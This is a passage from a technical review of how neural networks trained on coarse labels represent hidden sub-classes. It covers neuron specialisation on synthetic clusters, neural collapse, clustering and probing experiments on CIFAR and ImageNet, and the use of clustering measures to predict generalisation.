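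These accuracies are close to what averaging can achieve on SynthClust. An averaging classifier adds up all the flower centres, subtracts all the tree centres and uses the result as its template, which has 75 entries of +1, 75 of −1 and 350 zeros. A flower example's score has a mean of 5, because only its own centre contributes, but the noise comes from all 150 non-zero coordinates and has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150, or about 4.9. The score is therefore positive for about 85% of flowers and, by symmetry, negative for about 85% of trees. Carbonnelle does not make this calculation, but it follows from his description of the data.

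Since the 30 clusters are alike, no other linear classifier does better. The network is itself a linear classifier if it has no ReLU. The same is true if it has only one hidden neuron, because it can then only compare one weighted sum with a threshold. The 85% is calculated from the exact cluster centres. Estimating the template from 15,000 noisy examples instead, by subtracting one class mean from the other, gives an expected accuracy of about 84%.

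Separate features can do much better. A classifier that compares an example with all 30 centres and chooses the class of the best match would be right more than 99.9% of the time, because each comparison includes noise from only five coordinates. Carbonnelle's full network, at 96.1%, falls between the two, so it must use more than the class average but doesn't make full use of the clusters.

The low-noise network still had 1,000 ReLU neurons, so it could have specialised. But at a noise level of 0.1, the averaged template's score has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 1.2, so the template misclassifies about one example in 45,000. A training set of 15,000 would probably contain no difficult examples, and training would then do little to move the network beyond the average. Carbonnelle does not say how noisy the test data for this network were. An averaging network would be almost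 perfect at a noise level of 0.1, so this network's low test score suggests that he tested it on the original data.

### When the average is good enough

The same arithmetic reconciles these results with feature averaging. For k orthogonal clusters with centres of length L and noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the averaged template's score has a mean of L² and a standard deviation of σL√k, a ratio of L/(σ√k). The table gives this ratio for SynthClust and for the synthetic experiment of Li and colleagues, which had 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and a noise level of 1.

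| Data | Mean score divided by noise | Examples that the average classifies correctly | Observed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthClust, noise 0.4 | 1.02 | 85% | Specialise |
| SynthClust, noise 0.1 | 4.1 | over 99.99% | Respond to the whole class |
| Li and colleagues | 17.5 | practically all | Average |

Li and colleagues' theorem requires at least k¹⁰ dimensions, up to a constant, which makes the ratio even larger than in their experiment. The theorem therefore covers only data that the average classifies almost perfectly, and SynthClust at its usual noise level is far outside that range.

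The two studies differ in more than noise. Li and colleagues found that averaging also depended on small starting weights and a small learning rate, and Carbonnelle used a different training algorithm. His low-noise run is better evidence about noise than a comparison of the two studies, because it changes only the training data. Its result also agrees with Li and colleagues' adversarial training experiment, in which neurons became more specific once deliberate perturbations had made the average unreliable.

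The ratio falls as the number of clusters grows. If this account is right, a class with many sub-classes should encourage specialisation more than a class with two, provided the length of the centres and the noise stay the same. Carbonnelle did not vary the number of clusters, so his experiments do not test this prediction.

### Fewer examples, dropout and pre-training

When Carbonnelle trained the network on only 1,500 examples, its accuracy fell to 80.98% and the clusters within a class moved apart less. Classifying with an average estimated from so few examples would also give about 81% accuracy. The match may be partly luck, because the network still separated its clusters to some extent.

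Two changes to training raised the accuracy and strengthened the separation without adding labelled examples for the task. The first, dropout, set each input coordinate to zero with a probability of one half during training, and accuracy rose to 88.57%. Carbonnelle suggests that dropout helps by creating difficult examples. This is supported by the fact that, with half of the coordinates missing, the averaged template would misclassify about 25% of training inputs instead of 15%.

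The second was pre-training. Carbonnelle first trained the network on all 15,000 inputs, with the 30 clusters assigned to the two classes at random. He then continued training on the 1,500 examples with the original classes and reached 88.13%. Pre-training left neurons that already distinguished the clusters, and the network could reuse them even though the random classes gave no reliable information about which clusters belong together in the second task.

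Both results exceed the 85% limit for linear classifiers, so these networks must use the cluster structure in some way. Pre-training may have helped by producing specialised neurons, but it also gave the network ten times as many inputs, from which it could have learned which 150 coordinates carry information. Carbonnelle did not separate these two effects. He also trained a network with five hidden layers on SynthClust, and some of its neurons singled out one cluster.

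### Opposite modes

Neurons can specialise without noise if the modes of a class lie on opposite sides of the origin, because their average is then zero. Braun and Imaizumi (2026) study such a case in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*. The inputs are Gaussian and the label depends only on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign, so each class fills two opposite quadrants in the plane of these coordinates.

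The neurons of a two-layer ReLU network provably split into four groups during training, one for each quadrant. The sign of a neuron's output weight determines its class, and its starting direction determines which of that class's two quadrants it comes to respond to most strongly. Early in training, the component of its weights along its class's diagonal grows by a nearly constant factor at each step, while the component along the other diagonal stays small. A neuron that points exactly towards one quadrant is off for every input in the opposite one, so the two modes of a class activate different neurons.

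This result uses ordinary ReLUs and trains both layers at once, so it is more realistic in those respects than many earlier proofs. But its guarantee on the loss is weak, because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log log d), where d is the number of dimensions. For a million dimensions, that factor is still about 0.6. In simulations by Braun and Imaizumi, the four groups formed as predicted.

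### Clusters that need different answers

Carbonnelle plotted only ten neurons, chosen for their large output weights, so we cannot tell from his figures how common specialisation is. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues measured this in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), using networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. The networks had to predict a number instead of a class (regression). Each cluster had its own rule for computing that number, and the networks received no cluster labels.

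The first experiment used data with 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. One group of 25 coordinates identified the cluster. A second group of 25 contained one relevant coordinate for each cluster, and the last ten coordinates were irrelevant. For an input from cluster 3, for example, the answer was a fixed nonlinear function of the third coordinate in the second group. A neuron that specialised in this cluster would need weights on only two coordinates, one to identify the cluster and one to compute the answer.

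Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if the cosine between its weights and the plane spanned by one cluster's two directions was at least 0.9. They counted only active neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total size of the weights by their measure. A neuron can meet this threshold and still respond to other clusters, so they also measured how much of its squared activation came from its own cluster. A second experiment used 50 clusters with non-orthogonal directions.

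| Activation function | 25 clusters: specialised | Of these, respond mostly to own cluster | 50 clusters: specialised | Of these, respond mostly to own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 22% | 99.5% |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 78% | 46% | 75% | 65% |
| ReGLU, a ReLU multiplied by a second weighted sum | 44% | 96% | 75% | 99% |

When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons passed the 0.9 threshold, so the specialisation is not due to chance. But in the ReLU networks, only a minority of the active neurons specialised. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 10% that are both specialised and selective with 25 clusters, and about 22% with 50. The GELU networks had far more specialised neurons, but many of them also responded to other clusters. Weights that match one cluster are therefore not enough to establish a separate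 pathway.

A further test showed that the hidden layer as a whole represents the clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues described each input by the contributions of the active ReLU neurons and gave these descriptions to a standard clustering algorithm, along with the correct number of clusters. They then fitted a separate predictor within each group the algorithm found, and these did almost as well as predictors fitted with the true cluster labels.

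They also prove that specialisation can begin at random. Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with very small starting weights and a cubic rule in each cluster. Early in training, each neuron's weights turn towards the two directions of a single cluster, and the neuron's starting direction alone determines which cluster. Mixtures of clusters are unstable, so a small initial advantage for one cluster grows. The cubic term here comes from the task, but a cubic activation function had a similar effect in the proof by Yang and colleagues. Each cluster is equally likely to attract a given neuron, so with 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to cover them all with 99% probability. The theorem doesn't cover later training or show that the neurons respond only to their own clusters.

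Other theoretical work is less favourable to ordinary networks. Abedsoltan and colleagues discuss a 2025 result by Kawata and colleagues on a similar regression problem, in which a network with separate expert modules and a learned router detected the clusters. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary network could not detect them with comparable resources.

Regression also encourages specialisation more than classification does. In these experiments, a neuron that responded to two clusters in the same way would mix up the coordinates that determine their answers. A flower classifier can treat roses and orchids alike without this problem because both are flowers.

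## Training on coarse labels: which hidden sub-classes can be recovered

Carbonnelle generated the sub-classes himself, so he could follow them inside his networks. For photographs, researchers can merge labelled classes into superclasses so that the sub-classes are known, train a network on the superclass labels alone, and then search its representations for the original classes.

The classes merged under one coarse label may be related, like the five kinds of flower in CIFAR-100, or unrelated, like aeroplanes and dogs. The choice of classes strongly affects what a search for hidden sub-classes finds.

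### Neural collapse

A well-known finding suggests that the search for hidden sub-classes should fail. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image data sets, and kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Training can continue past that point because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, and it never quite reaches zero. In this late phase, the last-layer representations settled into a simple geometry, which Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse.

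Neural collapse has four parts. The representations of all training images in a class converge to the class mean (NC1). The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal and maximal angles between them (NC2), so for five classes the cosine between any two is −1/4. The weights of the final linear classifier align with the class means (NC3), and the network comes to assign each image to the class whose mean is nearest its representation (NC4).

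NC1 is the part that matters for sub-classes. Papyan and colleagues measure it as

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C,

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the global mean. The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is non-zero and gives zero in all others. The result compares the scatter within classes with the distances between them. It fell during training in all three families and on all seven data sets.

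If every flower had exactly the same representation, no probe or clustering algorithm could tell a rose from an orchid. Much of the theory of neural collapse also treats the two as interchangeable. It models the last-layer representation of each image as a free variable, so the analysis depends only on the labels, and roses and orchids share the label "flower".

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, include the input images that the unconstrained features model omits. For a three-layer network, they prove that NC1 holds approximately wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, and that the deviation from perfect collapse depends on how small they are. Real training stops while both are above zero, so it can leave some variation within each class, but their result does not specify what that variation contains.

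### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs, without regard to meaning: aeroplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels of this "Coarse CIFAR-10" until it made no errors on the training set, and confirmed that NC1 and NC2 developed as expected for five classes.

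They then computed the average squared distance between the last-layer representations of every pair of original classes. Both the labels and the pictures affected these distances, and the balance shifted during training. The distances within each original class shrank first, so at one stage the representations formed ten groups. The classes that shared a label moved together later. At the end of training, aeroplanes and dogs, which shared a label, were closer to each other than to the other superclasses, but dogs were still closer to other dogs.

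In a companion experiment, "Fine CIFAR-10", Yang and colleagues made the labels finer than the visible classes instead of coarser. They split each class at random into two, giving 20 labels, so no visible feature distinguished the two halves. The representations again formed ten groups early in training. Each group later split in two to match the labels, but the two halves of a class remained closer to each other than to the other classes. In both experiments, the representations first grouped images by visual similarity and later by label, but the later grouping did not fully erase the earlier one.

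To find out how much of the original labelling survived on Coarse CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Take the last-layer representations of the training images in one superclass and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data that tries to keep close neighbours together.
2. Divide the resulting points into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and do the same for the other four superclasses.
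3. Use the ten clusters as labels, and train a linear classifier on the original representations to predict them.
4. Apply this classifier to the CIFAR-10 test images, try every way of matching clusters to class names, and report the best accuracy.

The resulting accuracy was above 93%, about as good as a probe trained on the true ten labels or a ResNet-18 trained on them from the start. The appropriate baseline is about 50%, rather than the 10% of blind guessing, because the last step uses the true labels to choose the better of the two possible matchings in each superclass. Even if the clusters were random, that matching would be right for about half of the images.

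After 1,000 passes through the data, nearly three times as many as in the main runs, aeroplanes and dogs still formed separate groups in the t-SNE plot. Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the strength of the effect varied between them. Merging the classes in random pairs gave similar results, as did training a DenseNet-121.

A VGG network did not show the effect. The distances between merged partners shrank at the same time as those within original classes, and to nearly the same degree, even early in training. Yang and colleagues do not explain why VGG differs. Neural collapse alone can't account for it, since Papyan and colleagues found neural collapse in all three network families. Nguyen and Kornblith found that sub-class clusters in a VGG-16 are clearest in the first of its three fully connected layers. A VGG network might therefore separate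 the sub-classes but lose most of the difference before the last layer, the only one that Yang and colleagues examined.

### How collapsed representations can hold sub-classes

A made-up example shows how neural collapse and recoverable sub-classes can coexist. Suppose the last layer has two coordinates. Roses lie around (1, ε), orchids around (1, −ε), oaks around (−1, ε) and pines around (−1, −ε), with noise of standard deviation δ in each coordinate. The means of the classes "flower" and "tree" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so Σ_B is zero in the second coordinate, and its pseudoinverse discards the within-class variance there. NC1 is therefore δ²/2 for any ε.

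| ε | δ | NC1 | Distance from roses to orchids, relative to that from flowers to trees | The same distance in units of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 1% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0% | 0 |

NC1 has the same value for widely separated sub-classes (ε = 0.5) as for fully merged ones (ε = 0). More generally, the centred means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, and NC1 does not measure scatter in any other direction. With five labels, it therefore covers at most four directions of the 512-dimensional last-layer representation in a standard ResNet-18.

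Yang and colleagues computed distances over all 512, and these show that merged partners move close together. Their network therefore resembles the case ε = 0.01. The difference between sub-classes is very small compared with the difference between superclasses, but large compared with the noise around each sub-class. A linear probe can detect this small difference as well as a large one, because it can multiply it by a large weight.

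Collapse also limits how the network uses this difference. Under NC3, the final classifier's weights lie in the span of the class means. In the example, the output therefore depends only on the first coordinate, and the difference between roses and orchids does not affect it, even though the two are decodable and clustered. The difference may be a remnant of separate pathways in earlier layers, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Nguyen and Kornblith removed units to test for such pathways.

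*BioCLIP 2* (2025), which describes a model trained on biological images with 952,000 class labels, also finds that large variation within a species survives in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. This model is far from the usual setting, because the geometry of NC2 needs at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. Here that is 951,999, more than any ordinary representation has.

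NC1 is also limited to training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the representations of test images did not collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Sub-classes could therefore be easier to find among new images than among training images, although new images also vary more within each sub-class.

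Clustering after t-SNE can be misleading because t-SNE adapts its scale to the local density of the data and so enlarges small gaps. Group sizes and gap widths in a t-SNE plot don't measure distances in the representation, and t-SNE can even produce apparent groups in data that has none. The plots of aeroplanes and dogs therefore can't show that k-means would have found the same two clusters in the full representation.

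The match between the clusters and the original labels is harder to dismiss, because neither t-SNE nor k-means used those labels. Groups that were only artefacts of t-SNE would not have matched them. The match implies that an image's nearest neighbours in the last layer mostly belong to the same original class. The linear classifier also shows that a flat boundary in the full representation separates the sub-classes, even for new images.

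### Similar sub-classes blend

Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, whose members resemble each other, and the clusters in their t-SNE plots were much less distinct than those for aeroplanes and dogs. Among the vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the non-insect invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, while the other three sub-classes were easier to tell apart. The sub-classes were much better separated when Yang and colleagues assigned the 100 classes to 20 superclasses at random.

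Nguyen and Kornblith measured this contrast on larger photographs. They used BREEDS, which groups a selection of ImageNet classes by shared appearance. Its entity-13 version has 13 superclasses, such as "bird", "garment" and "wheeled vehicle", each with four ImageNet classes as hidden sub-classes. They trained on the superclass labels, then clustered the validation images of each superclass directly in the representation, without t-SNE. Their algorithm starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters.

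They scored the clusters by purity and by adjusted mutual information (AMI). Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common sub-class in their cluster. It rises with the number of clusters even when the clustering is no better, and reaches 100% when every image has its own cluster. AMI corrects for this. It measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its sub-class, scaled so that chance agreement scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The two measures showed similar trends in all their experiments.

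Clustering recovered little sub-class structure when the superclasses were natural. Purity was between 36% and 38% on three BREEDS data sets in the layer before the output of a VGG-16. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so four random clusters of equal size would reach about 31%. Scaling all representations to the same length, as in the main experiments, improved the clusters, but AMI remained low in every layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

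Nguyen and Kornblith then shuffled the hierarchy, so that a superclass might contain a bird, a chair, a boat and a fruit. AMI rose substantially throughout both networks, with the largest rise near the end. The task also became harder, and the ResNet-50's accuracy on the superclasses fell from 92.2% to 88.3%. Based on the rise in AMI, they suggest that a network learns separate features for sub-classes with little in common.

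Some of this increase would probably occur even if training had no effect. A bird and a chair look so different that almost any representation, even an untrained network's, would put them in different clusters. Since Nguyen and Kornblith clustered within superclasses, shuffling changed both the training labels and the difficulty of the clustering problem. Giving both networks the same four classes to cluster would separate the two effects. The extra gain in the late layers does suggest that training contributes, because an effect of the pictures alone should not depend so much on depth. The comparison of official and random superclasses in CIFAR-100 has the same weakness.

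The two studies still agree on the main point, that unrelated sub-classes stay apart while similar ones blend, even though they use different images, networks and clustering methods. The synthetic clusters of Yang and colleagues fit the same pattern, since they lost their separation as their centres moved closer together.

### A theoretical reason for the pattern

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analyse a simpler case that helps to explain it. They take a two-layer network with random weights and train its first layer with a single large-scale gradient step on labelled data. The resulting features have two main parts, the random features the network started with and a part that depends on an input x only through its inner product with a direction β. This direction is the average of the training inputs after each is multiplied by its label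 (+1 or −1).

If roses and orchids have the same inner product with β because both are typical flowers, the learned part of the representation is the same for both, and only the random part can distinguish them. Random features differ more between inputs that are less alike, so they separate a dog from an aeroplane better than a crab from a lobster. In this account, training adds a strong component that the sub-classes share, and neither creates a distinction between them nor removes the existing one.

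Yoo and colleagues measure how well two groups separate by the average inner product between their representations, with a smaller value meaning better separation. As their alignment with β grows, groups on opposite sides of the training boundary separate better, whereas groups on the same side separate worse. The analysis concerns classes absent from training, and they tested its predictions on photographs of subjects including cars, birds and products. It covers one training step in a shallow network, so it can't predict what a ResNet does after hundreds of passes through the data. As in the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the separation between sub-classes originates in the random starting weights.

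### Clusters that change from run to run

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained the same network several times from different random starting weights. The runs had nearly identical AMI scores in each layer. To check whether the clusters were also the same, they used the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of images that two clusterings treat alike (together in both or apart in both) and corrects for chance. A value of 1 means the clusterings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than random ones would.

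For natural superclasses, the index was low in most layers, so an algorithm might put two photographs of balls in one cluster after the first run and in different clusters after the second. The index was higher mainly in the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled superclasses, where the clusters also matched the true sub-classes best.

These results suggest that a natural superclass often has no clear gaps in the representation. A clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as it is asked for, and if the images of a superclass form one continuous cloud, small differences between runs will move the boundaries. When a superclass contains both birds and chairs, there is a real gap between them, and each run separates them. Stability across runs is therefore a useful check on any claim that a network has divided a class into modes, particularly when there are no hidden labels to score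 the clusters against.

Sub-class information can remain even when stability is low, because a probe can still divide a continuous cloud of points, as with the flowers spread evenly along a line.

### Architecture and loss

Vision transformers gave less distinct sub-class clusters than ResNets. The highest AMI in any layer of a ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, was below that of a ResNet-50 on both the natural and the shuffled version of entity-13. On the shuffled version it was also below that of a VGG-16. Nguyen and Kornblith describe the transformers as less clusterable than ResNets of similar performance, but in their own results the ViT-B was less accurate than the ResNet-50. Its superclass accuracy was 81.3% against 92.2% on the natural version, and 72.6% against 88.3% on the shuffled version.

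Each network had only about 68,000 training images, and vision transformers usually need far more. The transformers' weak clusters may reflect worse features overall rather than a tendency to merge sub-classes. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would show which explanation is right.

When Nguyen and Kornblith changed the loss function from cross-entropy to squared error, which penalises the squared difference between the outputs and their targets, AMI hardly changed in most of a ResNet-50 but dropped in the last few layers. Earlier work had found that squared error separates the training classes more strongly. In the final layers, this stronger separation seems to come with a loss of detail within each class.

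The evidence on other losses and on regularisers comes from a different design, in which Nguyen and Kornblith used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels to cluster images from four other data sets, including one with 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Squared error again gave the worst clusters. Dropout and label smoothing gave better clusters than plain cross-entropy, especially for the pet breeds. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes.

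The methods rank differently under linear probes. An earlier comparison of the same networks found that plain cross-entropy gives the best features for linear classifiers on new tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* likewise finds that regularisers which raise ImageNet accuracy are very harmful when a new classifier is trained on the fixed features of the last hidden layer.

A representation can therefore become better clustered and less informative at the same time. One possible reason for this with the pets is that 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Pulling images of a known breed closer together makes its cluster easier to find but also removes details that a probe could have used to recognise something new.

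### When the loss asks for collapse

Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) pulls the representations of two images together if they share a label and pushes them apart if they do not. If the network could produce any arrangement of points, the loss would be lowest when each class collapsed to a single point. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a network would be useless for telling sub-classes apart. The proof counts a prediction as correct only if the classifier rates the correct sub-class more likely than the wrong one by some fixed factor. By this measure, the error rate approaches 100% as the amount of data grows.

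They also measured how close real networks come to this limit. They trained on superclass labels, froze the network and fitted a linear probe for the original classes. For comparison, they used InfoNCE, a contrastive loss without labels that pulls together only altered copies of the same image. The last column of the table, calculated from the number of classes, gives the best result a probe could achieve if the representation contained only the superclass.

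| Data set | Superclasses / original classes | SupCon | InfoNCE, no labels | Superclass information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 / 10 | 51.8% | 77.6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 / 100 | 56.1% | 60.5% | 20% |
| MNIST | 2 / 10 | 95.4% | 98.4% | about 20% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 / 200 | 43.9% | 44.9% | 33.5% |

On every data set, networks trained on superclass labels kept less sub-class information than networks trained without labels. But the collapse of sub-classes was far from complete, even with a loss designed to produce it. The CIFAR-100 experiment used the same natural superclasses as the t-SNE plots of Yang and colleagues, which showed some sub-classes mixed together. A probe could still recover well over half of the original labels from a network trained on these superclasses, though with a different loss from theirs.

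Chen and colleagues attribute the large drop on CIFAR-10 to its having only two superclasses, because collapse is easier to achieve with fewer of them. But MNIST also has two and lost only three points. The way the classes were grouped may explain part of the difference. CIFAR-10 was split into animals and vehicles, so classes in the same superclass look alike, whereas MNIST was split into the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Handwritten digits are also much easier to tell apart than photographs of animals, so this comparison isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

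The 51.8% also looks low next to Yang and colleagues' 93% on the same ten classes. The two experiments used different losses, but Yang and colleagues also had five superclasses instead of two and merged unrelated classes, so contrastive learning may not explain the whole gap.

*Perfectly Balanced* also contains an argument that applies beyond this loss. If a very flexible network swapped the representations of one rose and one orchid, the training loss would not change, because both carry the label "flower". The same is true of cross-entropy. So even if the loss leaves room for variation within a class, it is no lower when roses lie next to roses. If sub-classes form clusters, something other than the label must cause this, such as a network's tendency to give similar pictures similar representations.

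Data augmentation, or training on cropped or recoloured copies of the images, seems to be important for recovering sub-classes. When Chen and colleagues left it out of their method, the accuracy of the sub-class probe fell by 35.4 percentage points. Their full method added to SupCon a term that pushes images of the same class apart and a second network that learns to reconstruct its input, which raised accuracy by 11.1 points on average over five data sets. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives how the settings of such a loss determine the variance within and between classes, and reports that balancing the two improves transfer to new tasks.

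### What finer labels add

The effect of hiding the sub-class labels can be written down exactly for cross-entropy. If a network gives a picture of a rose the probability p(rose), and p(flower) is the sum of its probabilities for all kinds of flower, then

−log p(rose) = −log p(flower) − log [p(rose)/p(flower)].

The left side is the loss with fine labels. On the right, the first term is the loss with coarse labels, and the second is the penalty for confusing roses with other flowers. For example, if p(rose) is 0.6 and p(flower) is 0.9, the fine loss of 0.51 is 0.11 for the coarse label plus 0.41 for confusion within the class, up to rounding. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) uses this decomposition to argue that fine labels can also improve coarse predictions if the boundaries between sub-classes largely coincide with those between classes. Coarse training drops the second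 term, so any sub-class structure that remains is a by-product.

*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) was among the first large-scale studies of sub-class recovery. According to *Grafit* (2021), Huh and colleagues grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127 coarse ones and tested whether a network trained on the coarse labels could separate the original classes. They also varied the number of images and classes, and concluded that most changes to the pre-training data made little difference to performance on other tasks.

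The loss of detail is more obvious with fewer coarse labels. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reduces ImageNet to 11 classes. A network trained only on these labels was worse at finding images of the same fine class than a network trained without labels to treat every image as its own class. Combining the two objectives worked better than either alone, and raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same fine class from 42.8% without labels to 51.4%. Coarse labels helped to distinguish the sub-classes as long as another part of the loss preserved the differences between individual images.

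More detailed labels also help when the network continues to train on a new task. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) pre-trains networks on labels from different levels of ImageNet21k, a larger collection whose labels form a hierarchy. After further training on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, the networks pre-trained on the most specific labels were the most accurate, and accuracy fell as the labels became coarser. With close to 1,000 pre-training labels, most of the benefit over the baseline was gone, although the network had seen many more images. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reports the same advantage for specific labels. These results show that fine labels lead to better features for the new task, but not which sub-classes the coarse networks had merged, because the further training changes the whole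 network.

Nguyen and Kornblith kept their networks fixed and found a smaller benefit. They clustered images from four other data sets using networks trained on either sub-class or superclass labels. Training on sub-class labels improved cluster purity only slightly for flowers, satellite images and car models. It helped much more for pet breeds, because some of those breeds were among the training sub-classes.

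## Surveys of trained models: does separating sub-classes go with better generalisation?

Networks trained on coarse labels often keep some sub-classes apart, but this could be a by-product that doesn't improve their accuracy. If separation helps, networks that separate sub-classes more should do better on new images. *Intraclass clustering* (Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2021) looked for this relationship in 528 trained networks.

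They trained 192 residual networks on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, another 192 on its 100 original classes, and 144 VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in eight hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): learning rate, batch size, optimiser, weight decay, dropout, data augmentation, width and depth. Most networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, so differences in test accuracy reflect how well they generalise.

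### Four measures of separation

Neuron selectivity measures how well a single neuron distinguishes one sub-class from the rest of its superclass. For roses, it is

(μ_rose − μ_other) / (σ_rose + σ_other),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's pre-activation, over roses and over all other flowers. Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on roses, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.2 on other flowers, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Its selectivity is 1.8/1.2 = 1.5. A threshold of 1.25 is then 1.5 standard deviations from both means. If the responses follow normal distributions, about 93% of roses lie above the threshold and 93% of other flowers lie below it. Even so, only about 78% of the flowers above it are roses, because other flowers are four times as numerous.

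To score a whole network, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer averaged the scores of the 30 neurons, from any layer, that were most selective for each sub-class, then took the median over the 100 sub-classes. Their other three measures also combine the highest-scoring neurons or layers.

| Measure | What it compares | Needs sub-class names |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron selectivity | A neuron's responses to one sub-class and to the rest of the superclass | Yes |
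| Silhouette score | Distances between images of one sub-class and their distances to the rest of the superclass, within a layer | Yes |
| Neuron variance | The standard deviation of a neuron's responses within a class, divided by that over all images | No |
| Layer variance | The standard deviation of the distances between images of a class, divided by that for all images | No |

The variance measures are based on the assumption that a neuron or layer that distinguishes the modes of a class will respond very differently to different images of that class. One neuron's responses varied 2.47 times as much within a single class as over the whole data set.

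### Comparing networks one setting at a time

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is the share of pairs of networks in which the one with the higher score also generalises better, minus the share in which it does not. A measure can get a high coefficient just by capturing one influential hyperparameter, such as depth. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore proposed a "granulated" version, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, averages the results for each hyperparameter, and then averages across hyperparameters. In their experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and otherwise guessed at random would score 0.362 on the ordinary coefficient but 0.11 on the granulated one.

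Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used the granulated coefficient to compare their measures with four versions of sharpness, or how much small changes to the weights raise the loss. Jiang and colleagues had tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, and sharpness measures performed best overall.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 superclasses | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron selectivity | 0.71 | not applicable | not applicable |
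| Silhouette score | 0.70 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Neuron variance | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Layer variance | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Sharpness, four versions | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.68 |

Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.73 means a measure ranks about 86% of pairs correctly, and 0.47 means about 74%. On CIFAR-10, layer variance leads the best sharpness measure by only 0.02, although Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer describe their measures' lead over sharpness as large on all three sets of networks.

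Much of the clustering measures' lead over sharpness also comes from two hyperparameters, dropout and data augmentation. Sharpness predicts generalisation poorly when these vary. On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, the published coefficients for the other six hyperparameters average 0.60 to 0.67 for the clustering measures and 0.38 to 0.60 for sharpness. The clustering measures still predict generalisation well there, but their advantage is much smaller.

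### The "rocket" neuron

Neuron selectivity predicts generalisation almost as well when measured with one neuron per sub-class as with 30 (coefficients of 0.69 and 0.71). One neuron per sub-class amounts to at most 100 of a network's 1,920 to 2,880 neurons. Including more neurons in the measure eventually made the predictions worse. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer infer that only part of a network separates any given sub-class, which would be a form of specialisation.

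They then examined the most selective neurons in a residual network with 82.31% test accuracy on the superclasses. The most selective of all was a neuron for rockets. During training, its responses to rockets gradually separated from its responses to the rest of the superclass, as if it had been learning the label "rocket". This resembles the winner-take-most pattern in Carbonnelle's synthetic data. A neuron for rays, the sub-class with the median selectivity, showed the same change to a lesser extent. Very few sub-classes had a selectivity close to that of rockets.

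The coefficient of 0.69 shows that the best neurons are useful for ranking networks, but the ranking could be accurate even if each of these neurons separated its sub-class only weakly. Selectivity also doesn't account for images outside the superclass. CIFAR-100 groups rockets with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, so a neuron that detects tall, narrow shapes could score highly for rockets and respond just as strongly to skyscrapers. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer did not remove the rocket neuron to see whether the network then failed on rockets, so the neuron's response is evidence of specialisation but not of a separate pathway.

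### Does separation cause better generalisation?

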